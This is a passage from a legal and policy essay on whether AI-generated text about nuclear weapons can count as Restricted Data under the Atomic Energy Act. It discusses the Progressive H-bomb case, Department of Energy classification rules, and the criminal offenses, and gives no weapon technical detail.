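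Bryan Siebert, who had held the same post, recalled that the government had considered some of KMS's technology classified long before SILEX. Weston-Dawkes also described a long history of officials approaching people in the private sector whose work might need review. He cited as an example the Commission's 1972 notice, which told anyone working on isotope separation to get in touch once they had demonstrated a process. Informal approaches therefore probably far outnumber formal decisions, and few would leave a public trace.

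### The Phillips design paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, used public information to write a paper describing a design for an atomic bomb. He had no clearance and no commercial plans. If the government formally classified his paper, it would be a closer precedent for AI output than the enrichment companies' work.

Zhang and Henderson state that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute under the Act, but they cite no document in their post. In popular retellings, the FBI often confiscates the paper. Even if that happened, seizing a paper is different from deciding that the information in it is Restricted Data.

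Quist's list of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data from 1950 to 2001 does not include Phillips, and Weston-Dawkes and Siebert did not mention him in the recollections that Secrecy News published. These omissions are weak grounds for doubt, because the two officials were speaking from memory and Quist does not present his list as complete.

The confusion may have arisen because no regulation in 1976 required a signed determination for private information. An official who believed in the born-secret doctrine could have told Phillips or his university that the paper contained Restricted Data. People could fairly describe that as the government classifying the paper, even though it would have left no order on record. No such order appears to be public, so the claim of formal classification remains unproven. Phillips published a book about the episode in 1978.

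### From a few agreements to millions of outputs

Leaving Phillips aside, three of the four known cases concerned uranium enrichment. The exception was KMS, which was trying to produce energy but had its work classified because its method resembled a weapon. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, since companies can sell enriched uranium to power stations but have no market for bomb designs.

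Disputes with writers, by contrast, have been about weapon design. In 1950, according to Quist, Scientific American cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 The Progressive refused a similar request and the government sued. Secrecy News distinguishes such disputes from SILEX because they concerned information that the government already held and had classified, while SILEX was a new invention. Similarly, a model's description of a working weapon would often repeat, without anyone knowing it, something that a weapons laboratory worked out decades ago. Officials might then argue that the text was existing Restricted Data and that the Secretary had nothing to determine.

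The known cases are also a skewed sample. The centrifuge companies needed permits, KMS itself approached the Commission, and SILEX depended on cooperation between two governments. An inventor who told nobody would not appear in the record, so it does not show how often private people produce Restricted Data. It does not establish that the government could have forced an unwilling inventor to comply either, because the companies gave in before a judge had to decide.

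Companies like these had continuing reasons to cooperate, because running a commercial enrichment plant in the United States requires a federal license. A chatbot user needs nothing from the Department of Energy. A contract with that user would also do little to keep the information secret, because the model might write the same passage for someone else.

The volume of AI-generated text is a further problem. If a model wrote ten million answers a day and one in a million raised a serious question, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have ten texts to consider every day. In 2021, FAS still gave 2001 as the most recent year in which the government had classified private information.

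The precedents are more useful for dealing with AI developers. A large developer resembles KMS or USEC more than Phillips, because officials know where to find it and it may want government contracts or advice. The 1961 centrifuge rule is probably the closest precedent, because it set conditions for a whole field of work and did not depend on officials reading each result. But companies accepted that rule in order to get permits, and when the Commission later tried to write a regulation for everyone else, it gave up after five years.

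## Whether text drawn from public sources can be secret

Under the Department of Energy's rules, a passage can be Restricted Data even if every fact in it comes from a public library. The main court test of that idea is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which the government blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb for six months and then dropped the case. The decision is weaker support for the claim that combining public facts can create a secret than lawyers' frequent citations of it suggest, because the judge also found that one part of the article had never been public.

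### How Howard Morland assembled his article

In 1978 The Progressive, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked Howard Morland to write about government secrecy. Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force captain who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. The fullest account of his research is in *Born Secret* (1981), by DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues, all physicists at Argonne National Laboratory. Two of the four had advised Morland and all later gave evidence against the government, so they are not neutral witnesses. But they had also found technical errors in his draft and recommended extensive revision.

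Morland spent six months reading encyclopedias and the Congressional Record, interviewing officials and scientists, and touring weapons factories, often on visits the Department of Energy had arranged. He drew diagrams and kept asking knowledgeable people whether they were accurate. He also got a clue from a student in the audience at one of his talks. Morland called his method "a process of elimination based on what others told me". He wanted to show that the most famous secret of the arms race was easy to find, and that officials used the appearance of secrecy to discourage debate.

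He rearranged published documents, but he also tested his guesses on people who might know the answers. Two of the government's experts alleged in sealed affidavits that someone with access to secret designs must have guided him. If that were true, the case would have been about a leak and would show little about public sources. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the government's analysis and found no justification for the allegation. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute nobody.

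### The injunction

On February 27, 1979, the department received a copy of the article from the magazine's managing editor, who asked it to check the technical accuracy. According to Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the department's Director of Classification and an assistant secretary reviewed the article and determined that a significant portion was Restricted Data. (The rule requiring the Secretary's signature for private information came almost two decades later.) The department offered to help rewrite those passages, which made up about a fifth of the text. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8. Warren temporarily barred publication the next day.

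The government argued that the article would be Restricted Data even if it were "an original work product". It accepted that some of the information was already public but claimed a core of it had never appeared in print. It said the danger lay in presenting "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In its broadest form, the argument would let the government censor public-domain information if collecting it in one place threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

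The physicists disagreed about how much Morland had added. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne group, swore that a competent physicist could reach the same conclusions within hours from a diagram in the Encyclopedia Americana. Hans Bethe, whose own magazine article the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950, testified for the government that the step from the public literature to Morland's text took "extensive analysis and creativity". Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, wrote to Bethe that he was certain a group of scientists who laid the relevant public articles side by side would deduce the secret. Bethe replied that Kidder had found the real source of their disagreement, which was whether to consider the articles "independently, or collected together".

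Warren sided with the government on March 26 and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the case is decided. He had found concepts in the article that were vital to the working of the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. Warren also thought that even the public parts of the article had taken expertise to put together, because its author had to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and ask the right questions or guess correctly. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, something few other people who saw it could have done.

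He was unsure how dangerous the article was. He wrote that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He declined to appoint independent experts because he already had distinguished ones on both sides, and said that wise and patriotic people could disagree on the question.

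The judge ruled for the government because of a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would infringe a right that a later court could restore, but if he wrongly ruled against the government, the result might be nuclear war. This is a poor test of whether information is secret, because it would favor the government in almost any dispute about nuclear weapons, however weak its evidence.

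Warren seems to have hoped to avoid ruling. FAS had urged the two sides to settle out of court and warned that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered both sides a panel of five mediators and issued the injunction only after that failed. The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) called the injunction the first time a US court had in effect censored the press.

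### The library reports and the Hansen letter

Within weeks the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports on nuclear weapons, and for several years anyone could have read them in the public section of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

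Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), issued on June 15, left the injunction in place. He held that the mistake had not put the library reports in "the public domain". He relied on *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), in which an appeals court held that classified information is public only after an official disclosure. The court reasoned that readers discount rumors but believe an official in a position to know. That reasoning fits these reports poorly, because a government weapons report on the shelf of a government laboratory is about as authoritative as a source can be. Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the information.

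He also examined recent newspaper and magazine articles and found them vague and speculative. In his view, naming the exact concepts a weapon needs is quite different from mentioning many concepts that might or might not matter. Only Morland's article described all three concepts accurately and in detail.

In the same opinion, Warren explained that when he granted the injunction in March, he had found public information on possibly two of the three concepts but none on the third. Zhang and Henderson describe Morland's information as available in the public domain and attribute the trouble to his synthesis of it. According to Warren's findings, however, Morland had combined some public information with a concept that was not public. The case therefore does not show how Warren would have ruled if all three concepts had already been in print, each in a different place.

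The government's position finally collapsed because of Charles (Chuck) Hansen, a computer programmer in California. Hansen had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. In 1979 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy with his own design, partly to show how much an amateur could work out without having seen Morland's article. The department classified the letter and obtained a court order to stop the Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing it.

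On September 16 another paper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter anyway. The Justice Department moved to drop both cases the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. A department spokesman said the reason was the letter's publication, according to the student newspaper article *H-bomb article restraints ended*. The Progressive ran Morland's article as the cover story of its November issue.

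Hansen's letter is good but not perfect evidence that people could reach the same ideas without inside help, since he wrote it after months of publicity about the lawsuit. The government conceded in a sealed memorandum that suing the magazine had confirmed the article was essentially correct. The four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials had confirmed this in public affidavits, and the department classified their letter too.

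### Why the decision binds no other court

No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The defendants asked the Supreme Court to make the appeals court hear them sooner, but the Supreme Court refused on July 2, 1979, because they had waited almost three months before seriously seeking a faster hearing. That ruling, reproduced by FindLaw (1979), does not address whether the article was secret. The appeals court heard argument in September, but the government dropped the case before the court could decide it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on October 1 and gives no reasons.

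Warren's opinion is not precedent in the strict legal sense, although Parker (2009) writes in an encyclopedia article, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that it "continues to provide precedent" for decisions about classification. Warren was a federal district judge, and other courts do not have to follow district judges' rulings. The Supreme Court restated this rule in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), quoted by the legal research service Alexi, which says that a district judge's decision does not bind even "the same judge in a different case". The law professor's blog Nahmod Law (2011) notes that the Court concluded from this that such decisions do not necessarily settle constitutional law.

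Another judge could still find Warren persuasive, but Warren decided only that publication would "likely" violate the Act, which is all a preliminary injunction requires. He also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction even if the Act had not authorized one, so his result did not depend on the born-secret doctrine. DeVolpi and colleagues were right that the government preserved the doctrine undamaged by dropping the case, but this also left the doctrine without the appellate ruling it would need to bind anyone.

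### The rules on published information

A similar dispute today would begin with Part 1045. Under section 1045.60, as it appears in the eCFR, an unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data does not automatically declassify it, but the department will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". A convincing leak might therefore lead to declassification, but an anonymous forum post that happens to be right would not. There is some logic to this, since secrecy protects little once readers have good reason to believe what they have read.

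A writer who copies from a public source may still be copying Restricted Data. Section 1045.125(e) requires an official review of any document that incorporates open literature if the borrowed material might be Restricted Data. People with access to Restricted Data are best placed to warn the writer, but they are not allowed to confirm whether published material is classified or accurate. News organizations told the court in 1979 that earlier publication was "apparently no guarantee that the information has been declassified", and this is still true under Part 1045.

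Two other provisions help the writer. One is the consideration in section 1045.70 of whether information is already widely known. It covers whatever is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", including a conclusion that any expert would draw at once, even if nobody has published it. Postol's claim that a physicist needed only hours would be relevant here. But the Director of the Office of Classification can decide that the other considerations outweigh this one.

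The exception in section 1045.45(c)(5) gives firmer protection but covers only declassified subjects. In those subjects, the Director cannot classify new information that is already "widely disseminated in the open literature". "New" presumably means new to the department, since widely disseminated information is already known to others. Part 1045 does not define "widely". A fact on thousands of websites surely qualifies, but one published only in an obscure journal might not.

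The exception does not automatically cover detailed weapon designs, even widely circulated ones, because detailed weapon design is not a declassified subject. The exception also protects only the information that has circulated. If a thousand websites carry one fact and a thousand others carry a second, but none connects the two, the connection has not been widely disseminated.

### Association and compilation

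Section 1045.130(c) deals directly with such connections and recognizes two ways in which unclassified facts can make a classified document.

Classification by association applies when two or more different facts, combined in a specific way, "result in a classified statement". Suppose an encyclopedia states that engineers could have solved a problem by one of two methods, a trade journal states that the first method requires a particular machine, and testimony at a congressional hearing establishes that the engineers never had that machine. Each fact is public and harmless on its own, but a reader can infer from them that the engineers used the second method. If the choice of method is classified, a document that puts the three facts together in a way that reveals it is classified too, even if the document never states the conclusion.

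Classification by compilation applies to a large number of pieces of information, often similar ones, when their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify secrecy, even if no secret can be deduced from them. Suppose an expert selects 303 published measurements, none of which implies a secret, from a literature of 30,000. The list is still valuable because it spares readers from checking the other 29,697 and shows what the expert considers important. A list of three would rarely be enough, because the provision covers large collections.

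The two grounds also differ in who can use them. An RD Derivative Classifier may classify a document by association. Since these classifiers only apply decisions that officials have already made, the statement that A, B and C reveal must presumably be classified already. They can classify by compilation only if a guide covers that compilation. If no guide does, someone has to judge for the first time whether the collection is worth more than its parts, and that decision belongs to the Director of the Office of Classification.

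The marking rules follow the same logic. If officials mark a document paragraph by paragraph, each fact in a classified association carries the classification of the whole association, so they could mark fact A secret even though it also appears in an encyclopedia at a public library. Officials never mark the individual parts of a compilation, because no single part makes the compilation secret.

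Neither provision mentions private authors. If a private person assembled the list of measurements and no guide covered it, the Director would be making a new judgment about privately generated information, which section 1045.90 reserves for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. Officials have a better argument that an association requires no new decision, because the conclusion was secret before the private author reached it.

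### Whether combining public facts can create a secret

The best-known judicial objection to this idea comes from *United States v. Heine*, an espionage case against a man who drew on public sources for reports he sent to Germany about the American aircraft industry. The Espionage Act required the information to be to the "advantage" of a foreign nation. Judge Learned Hand (1945) reasoned that once information is public and available to foreign governments, that advantage cannot lie in "condensing and rearranging it". The Progressive's lawyers quoted the passage to Warren, and it was relevant because the Atomic Energy Act also refers to securing an advantage to a foreign nation.

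*Heine* has limits, though. In *United States v. Rosenberg*, the 1952 appeal of a couple convicted of conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union, the same appeals court later described *Heine* as a case about information that the armed forces had consented to make public. The government never consented to the release of Morland's third concept. *Heine* also involved a different statute, one without the Atomic Energy Act's sweeping coverage of "all data" on nuclear weapons.

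A related objection is that the Act's definition of Restricted Data excludes declassified data, so if the department has declassified A, B and C separately, nothing seems to remain secret. There is a good answer for association, because the conclusion that the engineers used the second method is a fourth piece of data, which nobody declassified. Compilation is harder to defend on the Act's wording, because a list of declassified measurements contains only declassified data unless the choice of what to include also counts as data.

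Mathematically, a correct choice among published options adds information that the publications lack. Imagine a device that requires 20 design decisions, each with two options, and suppose that a textbook describes all 40 options. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations. If only one works, a person who names it has supplied 20 bits of information, none of which is in the textbook. Settling only ten of the decisions correctly still cuts the search to 1,024 combinations. Warren similarly found that public sources suggested a number of possible designs, but that none correctly described the one the United States used.

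The calculation depends on whether the selection is right and whether the reader has reason to believe it is. Someone who picks a combination at random gives readers nothing they couldn't have produced themselves. This is why DeVolpi and colleagues thought that Morland's article had "essentially no potential value to another nation" without official verification. They probably overstated the point, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A capable group of physicists could test a proposed design with its own calculations, without official confirmation.

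The same reasoning limits how much the government can claim. An author adds little by choosing the right combination if any competent reader would choose it too. DeVolpi and colleagues therefore distinguish principles that a physicist can deduce from results that only an expensive program of nuclear tests can provide, and they would protect the test results much more strictly. This distinction is useful, but it makes the legal question depend on how much work an author has saved a capable reader. In 1979 Postol estimated that work at a few hours, while Jack Rosengren, a government weapons physicist, swore that it would normally take "a substantial investment of time and resources".

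## Applying the rule to what a model writes

A model that draws only on public sources can probably write text that meets the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data. But under the Department of Energy's regulation, most such text would stay unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy signed a determination. The hardest cases are those where the model arrives at information the government has already classified and no one notices.

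### Zhang and Henderson's argument

Zhang and Henderson start from the full born-secret doctrine, under which the Act classifies certain nuclear weapons information at the moment of creation, regardless of who develops it or how. They state this as settled law, but it is only one reading of the Act, the one that treats classification as automatic.

They then argue that using public sources is no defense, relying on the *Progressive* case and especially on the government's claim that Howard Morland's article was dangerous because it brought scattered concepts together. Judge Warren found that one of the article's three key concepts was not public, so the case better supports treating output as secret when the model supplies a missing idea than when it only arranges published ones.

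The next premise is that models can do this kind of work. It rests on a comparison with John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student. On this reasoning, the chance of producing Restricted Data rises as models approach his level. Models passed that level some time ago, so this is now the easiest premise to accept. But Phillips's paper is poor evidence that such work would be correct, since nobody built the bomb he designed.

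Finally, Zhang and Henderson treat a model's answer as a communication of the data. The offense in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to "whoever" has possession of, access to or control over the information and passes it on with a guilty state of mind. A model is not a legal person, although Zhang and Henderson sometimes write as if it might be liable. The Act's definition of "person" ends with "or other entity", but courts usually interpret a catch-all phrase by the list before it, and everything on this list is a human being, an organization or a government. The defendant would therefore have to be a developer or a user. A text could be Restricted Data even if neither had committed an offense.

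Zhang and Henderson are more tentative about AI systems that do scientific research on their own and might use tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They want the government to test such systems, and they leave open the question of when a synthesis of information becomes "born classified".

### What the signature requirement changes

On the decision reading, the signature requirement means their conclusion does not hold for most private output, at least until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary acts. The short version of their post does not mention this requirement.

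Zhang and Henderson could reply with the Department of Energy's explanation of the rule. *Information Classification*, the department's 1997 proposal for the regulation, states that the new procedure "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the born-classified concept, and that abolishing it would require amending the Act. The department also traced its power over private information to the Act's definition, and described the regulation as limiting who could use that power. This supports Zhang and Henderson's view that the definition covers private work before anyone signs.

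But the same proposal is hard to reconcile with automatic classification of new discoveries. The department wrote that the classification of a new weapon design that went beyond its predecessors was "not automatically prescribed" and that officials would decide it by applying specific criteria. If a weapons laboratory's design requires such a decision, it is hard to see why a chatbot's design would become secret without one.

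Old information is a greater problem for developers. In 1997 the department described the nuclear field as "quite mature" and expected most new information to add detail in areas its guides already covered. A model that writes something correct and secret about weapons is therefore probably repeating what a laboratory worked out decades ago. In that case, it is unclear whether the Secretary would have to sign anything. The heading of section 1045.90 in the eCFR refers to private information "not owned by, produced by, or controlled by the U.S. Government", and the regulation defines information as the facts themselves, apart from the medium that holds them. If a government laboratory established the same fact in 1962, officials could argue that the government produced the information and the model only made another copy. A person trained in classification could then mark the text using an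 existing guide.

The counterargument is that section 1045.90 gives information generated outside a government contract as its example of private information. That example concerns how the author produced the information, regardless of whether somebody else had it first. Under the government's argument, authors also could not know whether the signature requirement protected them, because they cannot see what is already secret. The government's argument is probably strong when a model reproduces a leaked document, since the information came from the government, and weaker when a model works out the answer independently.

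### Whether data need a human author

The Act's definition covers "all data" on its subjects and doesn't mention an author. At the head of the definitions in the U.S. Code, Congress also took the unusual step of instructing that its intent "should be construed from the words or phrases used" in them. That makes it difficult to argue that Congress silently meant only human work. *Restricted Data*, an entry in the Department of Energy's online glossary, restates "all data" as "all information". Machines have also always produced data about nuclear weapons. An instrument's record of a test explosion and the printed results of a computer simulation have no human author in the usual sense, yet nobody suggests that either falls outside the Act for that reason.

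In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the Act ties a copyright's duration to the author's lifespan. The definition of Restricted Data, by contrast, has no feature that depends on an author.

Export control law is a closer comparison, because it also regulates technical information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the legal definition of military technical data depends on what the information is needed for, so a missile schematic counts as technical data whether an engineer or a model drew it. The responsible agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on AI output when the article appeared, but its reading follows from the wording of the rules. The Atomic Energy Act's phrase "all data" is broader still.

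### Who generated the text

Unlike the Act, the regulation requires that someone generated the information. Section 1045.90 covers information "generated by private entities", and section 1045.10 applies to any person who "generates" potential Restricted Data. Since the model is not a person, its text must count as generated by the user, by the company running the model, or by no one.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models but gives the models no speech rights of their own. On this view, the model is a tool, like a calculator. That description fits when an engineer spends a week directing a model through a design problem, but it fits badly when someone asks a casual question and gets back ten pages of physics she cannot follow.

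According to a Just Security article on export controls, the most defensible choice of "exporter" is a company that both develops and deploys the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to apply. That reasoning holds when the model runs on the company's own servers, but not when a user has downloaded it and runs it at home.

The regulation treats generating information and generating matter separately, so the user could generate the information by asking for it, and the company could generate matter by storing the answer in a log.

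The signature requirement covers only information from private entities. If no one counts as having generated the text, it might therefore go to the Director of the Office of Classification under the ordinary procedure for new information, which would perversely give it less protection than an engineer's notes. A court would probably avoid this result by attributing the text to whoever ran the model. Whether that is the user or the company often makes no difference, since both are private, but it matters if one of them is working under a government contract or is outside the United States.

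### Whether the text has to be true

Language models state errors in the same confident tone as facts, so it matters whether false statements can be Restricted Data. The Act's definition does not mention truth. Read literally, "all data concerning" weapon design includes wrong data, so a nonsensical bomb diagram in a spy film would be Restricted Data. The regulation defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and although facts and knowledge are true by definition, data can be wrong.

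The regulation's "undue risk" test for new information is more useful here, because releasing a false statement usually poses no such risk. It might even reduce the danger, as when Germany's mistaken measurement of carbon led its wartime scientists away from graphite reactors.

But accuracy is a matter of degree. DeVolpi and colleagues found technical errors in Morland's draft, yet the government still sued over the concepts it contained. A design written by a model might fail as a whole and still include one correct, secret detail, or it might contain a mistake that a specialist could quickly fix. A true account of a real design that failed its test is also weapon data. The sensible question is therefore whether any part of the text is both correct and secret, even if the device it describes would never work.

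### Output produced abroad

Section 1045.45(a) makes the Secretary or Deputy Secretary responsible for deciding about information "privately generated by persons in the United States". Section 1045.90, which describes the same power, has no such limit, and neither did its predecessor in the 2013 Code of Federal Regulations. But the Department of Energy referred to "persons in the U.S." when it proposed the original rule in 1997, so the phrase is probably deliberate.

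The phrase most naturally means that the department does not claim the power to classify private work done abroad. It might instead limit only the Secretary's duty, leaving lower officials to decide about foreign work. That would give a physicist in France less protection than one in Ohio, which the department probably did not intend.

The Act's definition has no territorial limit. Under the regulation, intelligence about foreign nuclear programs "must first be classified as RD" before officials can move it into the category of Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. This includes intelligence about the programs of "subnational groups". So information held by Americans can be Restricted Data even if foreigners produced it, though this gives the department no obvious power over those foreigners.

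It can be hard to say where a model's answer was generated. Suppose a user in Paris sends a question to an American company's server in Virginia. If the company generated the answer, then a person in the United States generated it, but if the user did, the signature rule may not apply. If the user instead runs a downloaded model on her own computer in Paris, nobody in the United States generated the answer.

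A related question arose in export law in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever those users were. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model amounts to releasing its technology. It also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that each output might itself be controlled technology. Under export law, it would then matter who received each output and where, whereas section 1045.45(a) depends on where the person who generated the information was.

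### Four outputs under both readings

In each of these cases, an American company runs a model it built with its own money, and the user is in the United States and has no clearance or government contract.

| Output | Automatic reading | Decision reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a declassified report | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| New combination of public facts | Restricted Data if it reveals something in the Act's subjects that officials never declassified | Unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs, unless a guide already covers the conclusion |
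| Correct new derivation about weapon design | Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it | Unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs |
| Plausible error about weapon design | Probably unclassified, though a literal reading would include it | Unclassified, with little reason for anyone to classify it |

A model's paraphrase of a released report is not Restricted Data if officials deliberately declassified the information, because the definition excludes declassified data no matter who restates them. The answer is less clear if officials released the report by mistake. Judge Warren refused to treat the weapons reports on the open shelves at Los Alamos as public, so a paraphrase of them could still have been Restricted Data.

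Redactions cause another difficulty. An article in Lawfare compares working out blacked-out text to a game of guessing the missing word. Models may be good at it because they can learn patterns that human analysts miss across a large set of documents. If a model summarizes a redacted report and fills a gap correctly, the summary contains information that officials decided to withhold. The government could call that information existing Restricted Data on either reading.

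A Canisius University blog post shows how easily a model combines sources. The author gave ChatGPT descriptions of two invented creatures, and it drew a conclusion that neither description stated, that one might dislike the other's barking. Classification by association applies when a model combines nuclear facts in this way and reaches a secret conclusion. Officials would argue that they can mark the text without a new signature if a guide already covers the conclusion. Otherwise, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to decide.

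The definition of Restricted Data has no exclusion for published information, so it gives developers less protection than export rules, which exclude information that is already published or in the public domain. Just Security argues that even those exclusions may not cover a model's new synthesis, because it has not been published.

Suppose the user gives the new derivation to an agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, writing programs, running them and using their output. The agent calculates how a material behaves at the pressures inside a nuclear explosion, which nobody has published. Assume the result is principally useful only for weapons work, so officials would presume it is Restricted Data. On the automatic reading, the result becomes secret when it first appears in one of the agent's temporary files, perhaps hours before the user sees an answer, while on the decision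 reading that file is an ordinary private file.

If a weapons laboratory had already calculated the same number, officials could again argue that it was Restricted Data all along. A model that rediscovered a secret from the 1960s would then produce Restricted Data immediately, while one that discovered something no government knew would not do so until the Secretary signed. This is odd because Quist explained automatic classification by saying that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled while officials studied it.

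Suppose the agent makes a wrong assumption and its answer is three times too high. The number still "concerns" weapon design, so a strict literalist would call it Restricted Data, but it conveys nothing true about weapons, and officials would have trouble finding an undue risk. It may still need official review before publication. If that requirement applies to private people, it covers the wrong number as well as the right one, because both potentially contain a secret until a qualified person has reviewed them.

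### Telling a correct derivation from an error

An uncleared user generally cannot tell whether a number the model gives her is correct. If nobody has published the result, she cannot look it up. Repeating the calculation will catch a slip but not a mistaken assumption that both attempts share. Asking the model again helps if its errors are random, because the most common answer is then probably right, but a model that has learned something false will keep giving the same wrong answer. Some results are easy to check with independent physics, but others require data from nuclear tests, which only a few governments have.

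In its 1997 proposal, the Department of Energy wrote that identifying classified information in these fields takes both technical expertise and a classification guide, and most outsiders cannot see the guides. The department warned in its 2018 preamble that even authorized holders can be wrong.

In tests that Just Security describes, the Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fell under its military export rules. They could judge that models' answers would probably count as controlled data, but they did not have anyone manufacture the items to check that the answers were accurate. An outside expert's judgment of this kind may be enough when the legal definition depends on what information is for, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a statement about weapons is true enough to be dangerous.

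Officials with access to the secrets could often tell which of the agent's numbers is right, but their answer would reveal the secret. Chuck Hansen's hydrogen bomb contest relied on this by using the department's classification decisions to choose the winner. If a company sent the department both numbers and officials classified only one, the company would learn which to believe. The no-comment rule is meant to prevent such confirmation. Officials therefore have a reason to treat the two numbers alike, by declining to comment on either or by asking the company to protect both. In practice, a wrong number could end up under the same restrictions as a real secret without meeting the definition of Restricted Data.

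Automated checking has a similar problem. The Canisius post discusses having a model with access to Top Secret information check the answers of a model cleared only for Secret information. If the checker found Top Secret information in an answer, the model that wrote the answer would have to count as Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline immediately.

### How likely a correct derivation is

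By late 2026, a capable agent could probably derive some Restricted Data correctly, at least where the answer follows from known physics. Evidence from a year earlier is already out of date. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) found that on one modeling task ChatGPT "consistently remained at a high level of abstraction", and suggested that specialists could use its answers as an outline to fill in. The study also deliberately avoided export-controlled and other sensitive topics, so it was never strong evidence about weapons.

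The clearest evidence of change is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added that this was at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure.

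These are mostly software tasks, but an agent deriving a physical result also spends much of its time writing and running programs, so the skills overlap. If Theodore Postol was right that a competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions in a few hours, a problem of that length is well within the range of current models. If the government's witness Jack Rosengren was right that it took far more work, the problem might still be beyond them, though perhaps not for long.

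The Law Reform Institute's results support the same conclusion. It asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of equipment. The institute did not disclose the categories, so the results are not direct evidence about nuclear weapons.

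Models have become more capable but are still unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that if METR required success 95 percent of the time, no model would score well, because models still struggle with some tasks, including quick ones. A company's logs are therefore likely to contain correct derivations mixed with mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Results that depend on measurements from nuclear tests are much less likely to appear, since a model cannot work them out from theory alone. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a model has derived Restricted Data, but the no-comment rule would stop officials from confirming it even if it had happened.

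## What the Act forbids and how far free speech limits it

A model can generate Restricted Data without anyone committing a crime. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate or acquire the data with a particular state of mind, which a company will usually lack if it has never noticed the dangerous answer in its logs. The government could more easily seek a court order to stop the company from publishing the text, but the First Amendment limits such orders more strictly than punishment after publication.

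### The offenses

The Act and its offenses are in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. Three sections matter most for text written by a model.

| Section | Who can commit the offense | State of mind | Maximum penalty in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a), communicating | Anyone who has the data, access to them or control over them | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
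| 2274(b), communicating | The same people | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275, receiving | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 2277, disclosing | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff, plus anyone who conspires to disclose or receive | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is not authorized | A $12,500 fine |

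Section 2274 applies whether a person holds the data "lawfully or unlawfully", so someone who has never had a clearance can commit the offense. It covers "information" containing the data, which includes text in any form. It also lists a "model", but Congress in 1954 surely meant a physical one. The advantage can go to any foreign nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that almost the same phrase in the Espionage Act covers friendly nations as well as enemies, so helping a French weapons program would count.

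Section 2275 has no "reason to believe" version, so a curious student who asks a chatbot how a hydrogen bomb works and gets a correct answer commits no offense by receiving it. A person who asks in order to injure the United States may commit one even if the answer is wrong, because the section also covers attempts, and courts generally do not excuse an attempt just because it could not have succeeded.

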